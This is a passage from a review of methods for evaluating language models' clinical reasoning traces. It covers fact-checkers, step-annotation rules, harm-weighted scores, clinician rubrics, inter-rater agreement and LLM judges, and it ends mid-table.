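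Researchers classify these errors differently. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026), which covers a system for detecting medical hallucinations, has a separate category for each kind of error in the table. *Med-V1* (2026), a study of small models that check biomedical claims, groups false facts and unsupported details as knowledge errors, separate from reasoning errors. *MedPRMBench* (2026) counts swapped medical facts, disregard for the patient's circumstances and reversed cause and effect as errors in a step. Two benchmarks could therefore give the same trace different shares of correct steps even if they agree on the medical facts.

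*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* scores the first two kinds under factual accuracy, and scores invalid inferences on a separate scale. In borderline cases, a finding that isn't in the record counts as unsupported even if it is plausible, but a clinically defensible inference is allowed if the model words it with suitable caution. For a patient who hasn't had an ultrasound, "she may have a clot in her leg" would pass, but "her ultrasound showed a clot" would fail.

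A checker that doesn't allow for clinical inference rejects too many valid claims. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) tested checkers on clinical notes written by AI. The first flagged "dyspnea on exertion" as unsupported when the patient had spoken of getting breathless on the stairs, which means the same thing. A second, which allowed for clinical inference, accepted most such claims but still rejected a note that a patient was allergic to sulfonamides when the patient had mentioned only penicillin.

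### Dividing a step into claims

One step can contain several claims, so many checkers first split the text into atomic facts, the smallest statements they can verify alone. Splitting can change the meaning. For *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), two doctors reviewed 46 atomic facts that a model had extracted from 20 sentences and rated 96.4% as faithful to the source. In one failure, the source reported that melatonin reduced the toxicity of chemotherapy in "some studies", but the extracted fact left out "some studies".

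Traces depend heavily on qualifiers. "A normal D-dimer result rules out a clot in low-risk patients" is broadly true, but without "in low-risk patients" it is false and dangerous. If the splitter drops the qualifier, the model loses a mark for an error it didn't make.

### Where checkers get their facts

A clinician can check a claim from memory and judge whether it applies to the patient. But a lung specialist may not know the latest recommended dose of a cancer drug, and experts often disagree. In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, three experts checked facts from summaries of cancer research and agreed only moderately with one another (kappa 0.43).

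Checking answers against guidelines gives every checker the same standard. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that does this. GPT-4o first splits each answer into atomic facts, with a median of seven per answer. For each fact, the program retrieves the seven most similar guideline passages, and GPT-4o labels the fact true or false. The program then rewrites the false facts and rechecks them, up to three times, before correcting the whole answer.

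Medical experts compared the verdicts with their own.

| Questions | False facts caught | True facts accepted | "False" verdicts that were right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prostate cancer, used to develop the checker | 78% | 96% | 66% |
| Prostate and breast cancer, new questions | 47% | 100% | 100% |
| Real cases from a tumour board | 46% | 99% | 85% |
| Neurology | 52% | 100% | 86% |

On new material the checker rarely rejected a true fact, but it missed about half of the false ones, so a factuality score based on it would be too high. Suppose a set of traces contains 100 claims, 10 of them false. With the tumour board figures, the checker would flag 4.6 of the false claims and 0.9 of the true ones on average, and would report a factuality of 94.5% instead of the correct 90%.

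The wording of the instructions also affects the scores. When Vladika and colleagues added four worked examples to each prompt, the share of false facts caught rose from 44% to 78%, but the share of "false" verdicts that were right fell from 95% to 61%. Two evaluators using the same model and guidelines could therefore report different factuality for the same traces.

Human verdicts are also an imperfect standard. Four physicians judged the new cancer questions, and all four agreed in 85% of cases. Their kappa was only 0.16 because almost every verdict was "correct", so most of the agreement would be expected by chance.

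Guidelines can also fail because of what they contain:

- **They don't describe the patient.** No guideline records that this woman had knee surgery three weeks ago. Vladika and colleagues let the checker use the question as a source, so that it wouldn't reject such facts.
- **They go out of date.** Older guidelines recommended warfarin for most people with a clot in the lung, while newer ones usually prefer drugs such as apixaban. A checker with the old document could mark the better recommendation wrong.
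- **They don't settle every question.** Doctors disagree about whether some patients with a very small clot at the edge of the lung need a blood thinner at all. A checker that can answer only "true" or "false" has to take a side.

Disagreement of this last kind can make a sound model look wrong. *Med-V1* reports that in some of its model's apparent errors the reasoning and answer were acceptable, while in others the claim was ambiguous or the official label was open to dispute. An evaluator could label such steps "disputed", exclude them from the calculation and report how many there were. The report should also give the date and version of each guideline.

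Web search, which Qiu and colleagues used, covers more topics and finds newer advice. But a search engine doesn't rank pages by medical accuracy, and the top three results may repeat a common misconception or apply to a different kind of patient.

A collection of medical literature excludes the worst pages but may not contain the fact in question. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small model answered 51.4% of 500 difficult *JAMA* cases correctly unaided and 45.4% when it retrieved a textbook passage at every step. The researchers attribute the drop to gaps in the textbooks and to passages on the right subject but irrelevant to the step. On 600 exam questions, with a better-matched collection and a more careful search, retrieving at every step made almost no difference (61.3% against 61.7% unaided). These tests measured the accuracy of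 answers, not of verdicts on steps, but the same passages could mislead a judge.

### The annotation rules of the PULSE study

PULSE is a method for predicting which steps contain false claims, so that a model can look up evidence only where it needs to. Zhao and colleagues needed thousands of labelled steps to train and test it, and they used these rules:

- A step is wrong if it makes at least one claim that is incorrect or that established knowledge doesn't support.
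- The judge assesses each step independently, so an error elsewhere in the trace doesn't count against it.
- A step that repeats an earlier false claim is also wrong. The researchers call this an inherited error.
- A step that reasons validly from an earlier false premise isn't wrong unless it makes a false claim of its own.

One example is a seven-step trace about the blood flow pattern seen on ultrasound in leg veins. The correct answer is monophasic (one phase), but the model chose triphasic, which is typical of arteries. The first four steps are accurate background. Step 5 contains the false claim that flow in these veins is usually triphasic, step 6 contains a made-up mechanism to explain it, and step 7 repeats the claim while choosing the answer. Three of the seven steps are wrong, so factuality is 4 ÷ 7, or 57%.

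*MedEvo* (2026) instead has the annotator mark the earliest consequential error as primary and list later failures as secondary. Step 5 would then be the primary error. This rule is more useful to a developer who wants to know what went wrong first, whereas the PULSE rules show how much of the text a reader can believe.

The last PULSE rule can pass a dangerous step. For example, a trace might state that a normal D-dimer result rules out a clot in every patient, then continue, "If so, a normal result would mean that she can go home." The second step follows from the first and makes no false claim of its own, so only the first counts as wrong, even though the second could send a woman home with a clot in her lung.

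A GPT model, which was given the question, the correct answer and the whole trace, labelled about 10,000 steps. Two graduate students then checked labels against medical and biological references. They reviewed every trace that ended in a wrong answer and 100 that ended in a right one. In those 100, the labels were more than 95% accurate. The students reviewed different questions, so there is no measure of their agreement.

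### Where the errors occurred

The share of false steps varied with the questions.

| Questions | Steps | False steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical exams, used to train the detector | 4,348 | 26.0% |
| Medical exams, used to test it | 1,483 | 36.4% |
| Biology | 4,257 | 22.1% |

Zhao and colleagues attribute the highest figure to questions that the model often answered wrongly. They used small models from 2024, so today's leading models should make fewer errors. They don't report whether early or late steps are more often false.

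The false steps seldom sounded uncertain. In a slightly smaller set of 1,464 medical steps, 36.3% were false. After the researchers removed every step with a word such as "may", "possibly" or "unclear", 35.1% of the remaining 1,365 were false. These figures imply that about half of the hedged steps were false, but that those made up only about a tenth of all false steps, so a doctor who double-checked only the hedged steps would have missed most of the false ones.

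A model processes text by passing a numerical representation of it through a series of layers. The study found that this representation changed more erratically from one layer to the next for false steps, particularly in the middle and later layers. Given one false and one true step from the medical test questions, the detector would rank the false one as riskier about 75% of the time. It needs access to the model's internals, so outside evaluators can't use it on closed models.

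Zhao and colleagues also tested whether correcting the flagged steps improved the answers. On 1,511 *JAMA* cases, the model's accuracy rose from 50.3% to 58.8% when it looked up facts for flagged steps and rewrote them, and to 55.3% when it did the same for randomly chosen steps. This suggests some of the false steps contributed to wrong answers. The size of the gain is less informative because GPT-5.1 had seen the correct answers when it wrote the collection of facts, although the researchers filtered out statements that gave an answer away.

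### One dangerous error among nineteen true steps

Suppose a 20-step trace about the woman with the swollen calf contains 19 true steps and the false claim that a normal D-dimer result would make it safe to send her home. Its factuality is 19 ÷ 20, or 95%. A 20-step trace that only slightly misstated how common clots are after knee surgery, and was otherwise true, would also score 95%. With 30 more true and useful steps, the dangerous trace would score 49 ÷ 50, or 98%.

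Evaluators grade each error in a trace by the harm it could do. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) uses four grades, from low to critical, and judges each error by the information the model had at that point. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians rated the harm from wrong next steps on a World Health Organization scale of none, mild, moderate, severe and death.

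*TeleMedBench* (2026), which tests models in online consultations, separates errors that could mislead a patient from low-risk knowledge errors. It also has a category for insufficient rigour, which includes overly absolute statements that aren't clear factual errors. "A D-dimer test rules out a clot" could fall into that category when the patient is at low risk. For this woman it could be a severe error, so a rater can't grade the sentence without knowing the patient's circumstances.

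Raters can agree fairly well about harm. In *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026), two reviewers scored each of 64 responses. Their agreement was 0.94 on whether the final answer was correct and 0.84 on potential for harm, where 1 is perfect agreement. Across the whole review, 46.1% of responses were wrong answers with low or moderate potential for harm and another 38.2% fell into the worst category, a difference that a single count of wrong answers would have hidden.

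The grades can be combined by weighting each step by the harm it would do if it were false. The table below does this with weights adapted from NOHARM, in which Wu and colleagues base severity on experts' ratings of each action from 1 to 9. Recommending an action rated 3 is a mild harm, 2 is moderate and 1 is severe, and these harms have weights of 1, 8 and 24, the same as for omissions. The traces in the table are invented, and each contains one false step.

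| Trace | Unweighted factuality | Weighted factuality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 steps, all mild | 95% | 19 ÷ 20 = 95% |
| 20 steps, false step severe, the rest mild | 95% | 19 ÷ 43 = 44% |
| 20 steps, false step and five true steps severe, the rest mild | 95% | 134 ÷ 158 = 85% |
| 200 steps, false step severe, the rest mild | 99.5% | 199 ÷ 223 = 89% |

Weighting separates the first two traces, but the last two show that enough true text can still hide a severe error. This can happen in any combined score. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) tests systems that check proposed cancer treatments and scores their safety from 0 to 100. Approving an unsupported treatment carries the largest weight, 0.30, so a system that approved every unsupported treatment would lose only 30 points on that component. The study also reports results for each type of error, which would reveal this failure.

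An evaluator can report a safety flag beside the factuality score, so that a dangerous error isn't hidden in the average. A trace might then get "95% factual, one safety-critical error". *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* includes a flag of this kind. It also gives the lowest factual score, 1 out of 5, to any response with a false statement that could directly harm the patient, such as a wrong dose, however many true statements surround it. The absence of a flag is reassuring only if the checker is reliable, since one that misses half of all false claims will leave some dangerous traces unflagged.

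### A trial of showing clinicians the checked claims

Fact-checking can also affect how much clinicians trust a recommendation. *Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Adams, Marx and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 356 clinicians gave 7,476 ratings of their trust in AI recommendations for cancer treatment. Atomic fact-checking split a recommendation into separate claims and linked each claim to the guideline that supported it.

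The share of clinicians expressing trust rose from 26.9% to 66.5%. Average trust rose by nearly one standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.94). More traditional ways of explaining a recommendation had effects of 0.25 to 0.50 over the same baseline.

The trial was large and randomised, so it is good evidence that this kind of display raises clinicians' trust, but it did not measure whether they made better decisions. More trust helps patients when the recommendation is right and can harm them when it is wrong, so a hospital would need to know how much trust rose in each case.

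Vladika and colleagues describe their trial on real tumour board cases as a practical application of their method, but their checker missed more than half of the false facts. When they tested its ability to trace facts to their sources, its first choice of guideline passage was correct 75% of the time. A clinician might therefore see a false claim marked as verified, or a link to a passage that doesn't support the claim.

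Training physicians to use AI may not be enough to protect them from errors in its advice. NEJM Clinician describes a randomised trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy programme worked through six fictional cases and could consult GPT-4o. The group whose AI advice contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the group whose advice was error-free.

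## Having clinicians rate traces with a rubric

Efficiency, factuality and completeness scores all come from counting steps or claims. A clinician can instead read the whole trace and grade it against a rubric. This can catch faults that counting misses, such as a conclusion that doesn't follow from the evidence, but the grade depends partly on which clinician gives it.

### R-IDEA

*Development of a Clinical Reasoning Documentation Assessment Tool* describes R-IDEA, which Schaye, Miller and colleagues created in 2021 to help senior doctors give trainees feedback on their hospital admission notes. R-IDEA scores the section of a note that assesses the patient and sets out a plan, and has four parts worth a total of 10 points.

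| Part | Points | What earns them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretive summary | 0–4 | One point each for key risk factors, the main complaint, its time course, and medical terms that sum up the findings |
| Differential diagnosis | 0–2 | 1 if the possible diagnoses or their order are only implied, 2 if both are explicit |
| Explanation of the leading diagnosis | 0–2 | 1 for one objective finding, 2 for two or more |
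| Explanation of alternatives | 0–2 | The same, for at least one alternative diagnosis |

The long trace about the woman with the swollen calf would probably score 9. It loses a point because it never sums up her symptoms in a term such as "acute pleuritic chest pain".

A score of 6 or more counts as high quality. To set this threshold, four teaching physicians each gave the lowest and highest pass marks and failure rates they would accept, and the researchers combined the averages with the actual scores of 252 notes, 53% of which passed. The threshold therefore reflects what those physicians expected of trainees at one medical centre, not the point at which reasoning becomes safe to act on. A note can score 6 with a full summary and a ranked list of diagnoses but no reason for any diagnosis.

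The trainees earned most of their points from the summary, where they averaged 3.37 out of 4. They averaged only 0.49 out of 2 for explaining alternatives. A model could earn the same summary points by restating the record fluently.

*Clinical Reasoning and Knowledge Assessment of Rheumatology Residents Compared to AI Models* applied R-IDEA to models with a threshold of 7, so its pass rates aren't comparable with those of studies that keep the threshold of 6.

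R-IDEA also has a gap that matters more for models than for trainees. Schaye and colleagues didn't have the patients' full records, so they looked for signs of reasoning and didn't check whether it was accurate. They expected supervisors to judge both in practice. Consider this invented trace:

"A 54-year-old woman with recent knee surgery has two days of acute breathlessness and pleuritic pain. Pneumonia is most likely, given the pain on breathing in and the fast heart rate. A clot is less likely, because knee surgery alone can leave a calf swollen."

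Raters who followed the same practice could give this trace 10 out of 10, even though it leads a doctor to decide against a necessary scan.

Three of the physicians who developed R-IDEA scored the same 50 notes, with an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement. The tool it replaced had an ICC of 0.55. The improvement is uncertain because the 0.55 comes from only 15 notes and has a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.84. The physicians had also discussed 90 notes together while writing the new rubric, and those discussions may have improved their agreement as much as the rubric's wording did. Other teachers found the tool easy to use after a 15-minute introduction, but the study doesn't report how well they agreed.

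### Two rubrics written for language models

Jiang and colleagues at King's College London published *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* in September 2026 and revised it in October. The rubric covers seven domains, from factual accuracy to communication. Its four scales for the reasoning process each run from 1 to 5.

| Scale | Typical trace scoring 2 | Typical trace scoring 4 |
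| --- | --- | --- |
| Validity | Important conclusions don't follow from the stated evidence | The evidence supports every clinically important inference |
| Coherence | Gaps stop the reader from reconstructing the argument | The steps connect, with small gaps in signposting |
| Efficiency | Repetition or digression makes the important reasoning hard to find | The trace is focused, with minor repetition |
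| Completeness | One critical element is missing, which weakens or changes the conclusion | All critical elements and most supporting ones are present |

An inference is valid here if a clinician could defend it on the evidence available at that point, even if it isn't strictly proven. The pneumonia trace would score badly on this scale because dismissing a clot could lead to harmful care. It could still get 4 or 5 for coherence, since its argument is easy to follow.

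Because the rubric doesn't supply the medical answers, case writers must specify each case's decision point, acceptable alternatives and dangerous errors before anyone reads a response. Raters then record each underlying error once and note every scale it affects, so that one missed finding doesn't look like three separate mistakes.

The rubric is still untested, and Jiang and colleagues recommend piloting it on 10 to 20 cases. They note that even trained examiners using an established tool for assessing clinicians' reasoning reached only fair-to-good agreement.

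A larger test of a different rubric is under way. Agha, Jalil and colleagues (2026) describe the plan in *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They adapted the rubric, REACT-AI, from a tool for rating clinicians in simulated urgent care. It has 13 items in four domains: gathering data, interpretation, management, and reflection. One item is whether the response separates the most likely diagnosis from the one a doctor must not miss.

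Each item has behavioural anchors, which describe what the rater should see in the text for a score of 1 (minimal), 2 (competent) or 3 (proficient). The rater matches the text to a description instead of giving a general impression. The item scores are averaged within each of the four domains, and the averages add up to a total between 4 and 12.

Agha and colleagues' main question about models is whether extended thinking improves the reasoning a reader sees as well as the answer. Six models will each answer five unpublished urgent-care cases three times with extended thinking and three times without, giving 180 responses. Five experienced clinicians and two groups of medical students will answer the same cases. Agha and colleagues predict that extended thinking will raise scores most in the reflection domain, which covers uncertainty and awareness of bias. If automated judges agree closely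 enough with the clinicians on these cases, the judges will score another 100 cases on their own.

For four of the models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the researchers switch thinking on or off. For the other two developers, they compare different models, pairing GPT-5.5 with o3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with DeepSeek-R1. In both pairs the reasoning model is older, so a better score for the standard model might only reflect that it is newer. The researchers will also analyse the two groups separately, and the results will be clearer for the models where they only switch thinking on or off.

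The prompt asks for reasoning across all four domains, so the reflection scores will measure how well a model reflects when asked to, not how often it does so unasked. The researchers also dropped two of their original seven cases because the clinicians who wrote them didn't all agree on the ideal answer, which makes the scoring cleaner but leaves out cases on which good doctors differ.

Agha and colleagues expect results in winter 2027.

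### High scores and critical comments

In *Intelligence without intuition*, Knauer, Kalmring and Rodner (2026) asked five physiotherapy lecturers to rate three models from mid-2025 on five published cases of low-back pain. Some of the models did not show their thinking text, so the researchers told all three to summarise their reasoning step by step so that the raters would read the same kind of text from each.

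The main measure, conceptual reasoning, was scored from 0 to 10 and covered forming hypotheses and justifying tests and treatments. The table gives the median scores.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First hypothesis and choice of tests | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Hypothesis after the test results | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Treatment plan | 9 | 9 | 8 |

The medians for completeness, correctness, relevance and usefulness were also all 8 or 9.

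The same raters' written comments were much more critical. Gemini switched from a slipped disc to sacroiliac joint pain without mentioning its earlier hypothesis. o3 listed some of its tests without meaningful links between them. DeepSeek-R1 tried to reduce a patient's fear of movement while encouraging them to brace the abdomen, which the raters saw as contradictory.

Some criticism was inevitable because the researchers had asked the raters to describe weaknesses. But none of the five scales measured logical coherence separately, so a rater who noticed a contradiction had no obvious place to deduct marks. A hospital that saw only the median scores would not have known about these problems.

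One of the five raters left the main measure blank for every task, so 20% of those ratings were missing. Some raters said the instructions were unclear. The researchers, who had estimated the work at 15 hours per person, also suggest fatigue as a possible cause.

Agreement was poor. The ICC was 0.12 across all the scales and 0.00 for conceptual reasoning, even though that scale had the most detailed instructions. These figures are for the average of five raters' scores, and the overall ICC of 0.12 implies only about 0.03 for a single rater.

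An ICC compares the differences between traces with the differences between raters. Suppose two clinicians give each of four traces a score out of 10, and their scores always differ by one point.

| Traces | First clinician's scores | Second clinician's scores | ICC for a single rater |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very different in quality | 2, 5, 7, 10 | 3, 4, 8, 9 | 0.93 |
| Similar in quality | 7, 8, 8, 9 | 8, 7, 9, 8 | 0.00 |

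The clinicians' scores are equally close to each other in both rows, but the clinicians clearly agree about which traces are better only in the first. In the second, their disagreements are as large as the differences between the traces, so the scores can't be used to rank the traces.

The back-pain medians were bunched at 8 and 9, so the narrow range probably explains part of the low ICC. Knauer and colleagues suggest that the raters' varied training and a general lack of consensus about treating back pain also contributed. Either way, the lack of a significant difference between the models isn't good evidence that they reason equally well. The researchers estimate that it would take about 23 raters to detect a one-point difference reliably.

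Agreement also depends on what the raters judge. In *ChatGPT-4o in delirium recognition*, the ICC was 0.863 for concordance, which usually means a match with the reference diagnosis, but only 0.228 for clinical plausibility.

### Twelve pairs matched by correctness

A rater may prefer a trace simply because it reaches the right diagnosis. To prevent this, *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of traces whose diagnoses were either both right or both wrong.

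One trace in each pair came from a small model told to reason step by step. The other came from a system in which copies of the same model play different specialists. The specialists change findings in the case, check how each change affects confidence in the diagnosis, and discuss the results. For each combination of two models and three datasets, the researchers took one pair with correct diagnoses and one with incorrect diagnoses, for a total of 12 pairs.

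Two physicians rated every trace without knowing which method had produced it. They had more confidence in the specialist system's trace in 66.7% of their judgements, and in the plain one in 16.7%. The table shows how often the physicians agreed about the specialist system's 12 traces.

| What they judged | Same rating | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invented findings | 100% | 1.00 |
| Factual errors | 75% | 0.47 |
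| Critical harm | 83% | 0.00 |
| Completeness | 58% | −0.15 |
| Logical coherence | 42% | 0.35 |
| Efficiency | 42% | −0.39 |

Kappa is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the same agreement as expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance.

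The physicians agreed on whether critical harm was present in 10 of the 12 traces (83%), but kappa was zero. These numbers imply that one physician reported critical harm in two traces and the other reported none. They would have agreed on 10 traces whichever two the first physician had picked, so the agreement expected by chance is also 83%, and kappa is (0.83 − 0.83) ÷ (1 − 0.83), or 0.

Now suppose each physician had reported harm in six traces and they had again agreed on 10. Expected agreement would be only 50%, so kappa would be (0.83 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or about 0.67. The percentage agreement would be the same, but this time the physicians would mostly have reported harm in the same traces.

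Kappa can be very low when a fault is rare, even if raters agree about most traces. An evaluator should report both kappa and the percentage agreement, and have another clinician review the disputed traces. If raters report critical harm in only two traces, examining those traces is more useful than either statistic.

For scales with several levels, such as coherence, You et al. used weighted kappa, which penalizes a one-point disagreement less than a three-point one. Coherence could therefore have a kappa of 0.35 even though the physicians gave the same score to fewer than half of the traces.

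The preference for the specialist system is weak evidence that it reasons better. The two physicians compared only 12 pairs, and both are among the paper's authors. They found the plain traces wordy and repetitive, so they may sometimes have guessed which method produced a trace. The paper also combines the results for pairs with correct diagnoses and pairs with incorrect ones, so it doesn't show whether traces with correct diagnoses earned better ratings.

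The physicians also knew the outcome when the pairs were matched. Their screen showed the true diagnosis alongside the two predicted ones, so they knew when both traces had reached the wrong diagnosis.

### Whether raters should know the correct answer

Physicians judge the same reasoning more harshly when they believe it led to a mistake. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) asked physicians to look for cognitive biases, such as fixing on an early diagnosis, in accounts of how patients had been diagnosed. The physicians found twice as many biases when the outcome implied a diagnostic error, and they couldn't agree on which biases were present.

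For *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, Zwaan and colleagues had 37 physicians read eight cases each. They recruited the physicians from a society that works to improve diagnosis, so the physicians evidently showed this effect despite their interest in diagnostic error.

*Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome* also found that knowing the outcome affected physicians' judgements of acute care, although few of the physicians invited took part. *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* explains that reviewers who know the final diagnosis overestimate how likely it would have seemed at the time.

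These studies concerned care by human doctors, but raters of model traces are probably susceptible too. If they find more faults whenever the diagnosis is wrong, traces with correct diagnoses will score higher even when the reasoning is equally good. A study could then report a link between good reasoning and correct answers when its raters had created much of that link.

Hiding the correct answer has a cost, because raters need the reference reasoning to score completeness and may need it to spot errors about a rare disease. They could work in two stages:

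1. Without the reference, score validity, coherence and efficiency, and lock those scores.
2. With the reference, score completeness and factuality.

This only partly solves the problem. Most doctors would doubt a diagnosis of pneumonia in the woman with the swollen calf, whatever the researchers hide. Removing the model's diagnosis from the trace would often make the text impossible to follow.

An evaluator can measure how knowing the correct answer affects ratings by showing it to a random half of the raters before they score anything. If those raters give traces with wrong diagnoses much lower coherence scores than the other raters do, their coherence scores partly reflect the outcome.

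### Choosing and training raters

Two raters per trace are enough to reveal disagreement, and a third can settle it. In the REACT-AI study, a third examiner scores a response when the first two differ by more than one point on any item, and the final score for that item is the median of the three. On a three-point scale, the third examiner is needed only when one of the first two gives a 1 and the other a 3.

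Comparing models may take many more raters, as the back-pain study suggests, and also enough cases. If 23 clinicians rated only one trace, they could establish its quality precisely but would learn little about the model's other traces.

Scoring responses with a rubric takes a lot of time. Agha and colleagues estimate 15 to 20 minutes per response. They have 180 responses from models, up to 865 from students and 25 from experienced clinicians. Scoring each response twice would take about 535 to 710 hours, divided among three examiners.

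The raters' specialty should match the decision. An emergency physician or lung specialist could judge whether the woman with the swollen calf needs a scan, but an oncologist should rate a chemotherapy plan. A shared specialty doesn't guarantee agreement. The back-pain raters didn't always agree, even though they all practised musculoskeletal rehabilitation and taught at the same university.

Raters should also be independent of the system and the cases. Agha and colleagues use separate groups of clinicians to write the cases, set the standards, answer the cases and score the responses. The scorers don't know whether a response came from a model, a student or an experienced clinician.

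Before scoring begins, raters need to practise on traces from outside the study and discuss their differences. Agha and colleagues required an ICC above 0.85 on practice cases before scoring could start. They will recalculate the ICC every 20 to 50 ratings and retrain the examiners if it falls below 0.75. These checks would have caught the disagreement in the back-pain study early, when the researchers could still have rewritten the instructions.

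### Reporting agreement

A single figure for agreement can hide the scales on which raters disagree. The physicians in the 12-pair study agreed perfectly about invented findings and worse than chance about efficiency, and an average of the two would describe neither. For each scale, a report should give:

- The percentage of identical scores, with kappa for categories or an ICC for numerical scores.
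- The confidence interval, which will be wide for a small set of traces.
- The range of scores, because a narrow range lowers the ICC.
- The type of ICC, including whether it describes one rater or an average of several, and whether it counts it as disagreement when one rater is consistently stricter.
- The number of missing ratings and the reasons for them.

Evaluators should calculate agreement from the scores raters gave independently, before any discussion, because two clinicians who talk until they settle on the same score will always appear to agree.

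The rubric also needs a rule for handling missing ratings. A rater might leave an item blank because it doesn't apply, because the trace is too unclear to judge, or because the rater is tired after hours of reading. The King's College London rubric has separate codes for "not applicable" and "indeterminate", and neither counts as a low score. If raters often mark a scale "indeterminate", its wording probably needs to change before anyone uses it to compare models.

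## Using a language model as the judge and checking it against clinicians

Scoring traces takes clinicians so long that many studies use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output. In *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, experts took an average of 62 hours to score one model's reasoning on 500 questions. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, did the same job in 52 minutes for about 80 cents.

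The saving is useful only if the judge agrees with clinicians, and agreement varies by task. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), which covers 49 articles, found agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 on structured tasks. On complex reasoning, judges agreed with experts only about as well as experts agreed with one another. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, found that agreement also varied with the rubric and the judge model.

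### Judging with expert reasoning as a reference

The 62-hour figure comes from MedThink-Bench, a set of 500 difficult questions in ten domains, including pathology, pharmacology, prognosis and ethics. Two physicians independently worked through the reasoning for each question step by step, and a third settled any disagreement.

Twelve models answered the questions and explained their reasoning. For each expert step, the judge received the question, a model's whole explanation and that step, and answered yes or no on whether the explanation supported it. The score is the share of expert steps that got a yes, so it measures completeness.

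The researchers also tried a judge that didn't have the expert steps. From the question, answer and explanation, it estimated how many steps the question required and counted how many of them the explanation contained. They also used text-similarity measures to compare the wording of the explanation with that of the expert steps. Medical experts scored the same explanations.

| Method | Correlation with experts' scores | Agreement with experts' ranking of models | Models' average scores |
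| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | | | 0.45 to 0.76 |
| Judge with expert steps | 0.68 to 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.48 to 0.77 |
| Judge without expert steps | 0.01 to 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Text similarity | −0.17 to 0.45 | −0.39 to 0 | Varies by measure |

The ranking figures are Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Twelve models form 66 pairs. If there were no ties, the judge's ranking matched the experts' on 62 of those pairs when it had the expert steps, and on 35, just over half, when it didn't.

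The judge without expert steps gave every model a high score. It set the number of required steps itself, so it may have counted roughly the steps that the explanation already contained. Text similarity also fails, because opposite claims such as "a clot is likely" and "a clot is unlikely" share almost all their words, and because an explanation can look similar to the reference just by restating the question.

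The comparison may overstate how well the judge performs when it is given the expert steps. The researchers say in one place that the experts decided for themselves which steps each question needed, and in another that they looked for the steps physicians had already written. If the experts used the written steps, they and the judge worked from the same list, which would raise their agreement.

On average, experts agreed with 85% of the judge's yes verdicts, and the judge found 84% of the steps that experts had found. Neither figure directly measures how well the judge noticed missing steps. For MedGemma-27B, a Google medical model, the corresponding figures were 90% and 92%, and experts found about 76% of the steps. These three figures imply that the judge credited the model with roughly a third of the steps that experts considered missing. In one such error, the judge credited an idea that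 the model had raised and later rejected.

The choice of judge mattered more than the wording of its instructions. One model's explanations scored between 0.54 and 0.57 across five versions of the prompt. Larger judges scored the same explanations between 0.52 and 0.55, but three small Llama models scored them far too high, between 0.70 and 0.89.

MedThink-Bench also ranked some models very differently on reasoning and accuracy. OpenAI's o3 answered the most questions correctly, at 69%. MedGemma-27B and HuatuoGPT-o1-70B scored higher than o3 on reasoning but answered only 38% and 49% correctly. The researchers found partly valid reasoning behind some wrong answers and flawed reasoning behind some right ones. o3 may also have done some of its reasoning in hidden thinking text, which wasn't scored.

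### Judging without a reference

Most hospital cases don't come with expert-written reasoning steps. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) argues that if a judge can't tell whether an answer is right, it is unlikely to evaluate the reasoning reliably, because that also requires verifying several intermediate steps.

Results for completeness are discouraging. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) compared judges with clinicians on medical chatbots' answers to patients. Given one incomplete and one complete answer, the judges would pick out the incomplete one 49% to 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When judges wrongly called an answer incomplete, they had usually flagged a gap that didn't matter clinically.

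Kohli, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering*, tested judges on individual steps. They took 40 real cases from children's urology and had a small model, Qwen3-4B, recommend the next clinical step and justify it. A senior urologist and a junior physician labelled the 305 segments of its traces:

- 160 were correct.
- 74 were incorrect, meaning that they were wrong, contradicted the case or could mislead a doctor.
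- 71 were uncertain, meaning that they were plausible but vague, overconfident, incomplete or only partly true.

The researchers combined the last two groups into 145 problematic segments. Eight language models then judged every segment correct or incorrect. The researchers also used four of these models in a second method, which they call an audit. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of correct segments accepted, followed by the percentage of problematic segments accepted.

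| Model | Judging directly | Used in the audit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90 / 59 | |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 82 / 57 | |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 93 / 72 | |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 98 / 85 | |
| Gemma 4 | 99 / 77 | 52 / 39 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95 / 79 | 53 / 36 |
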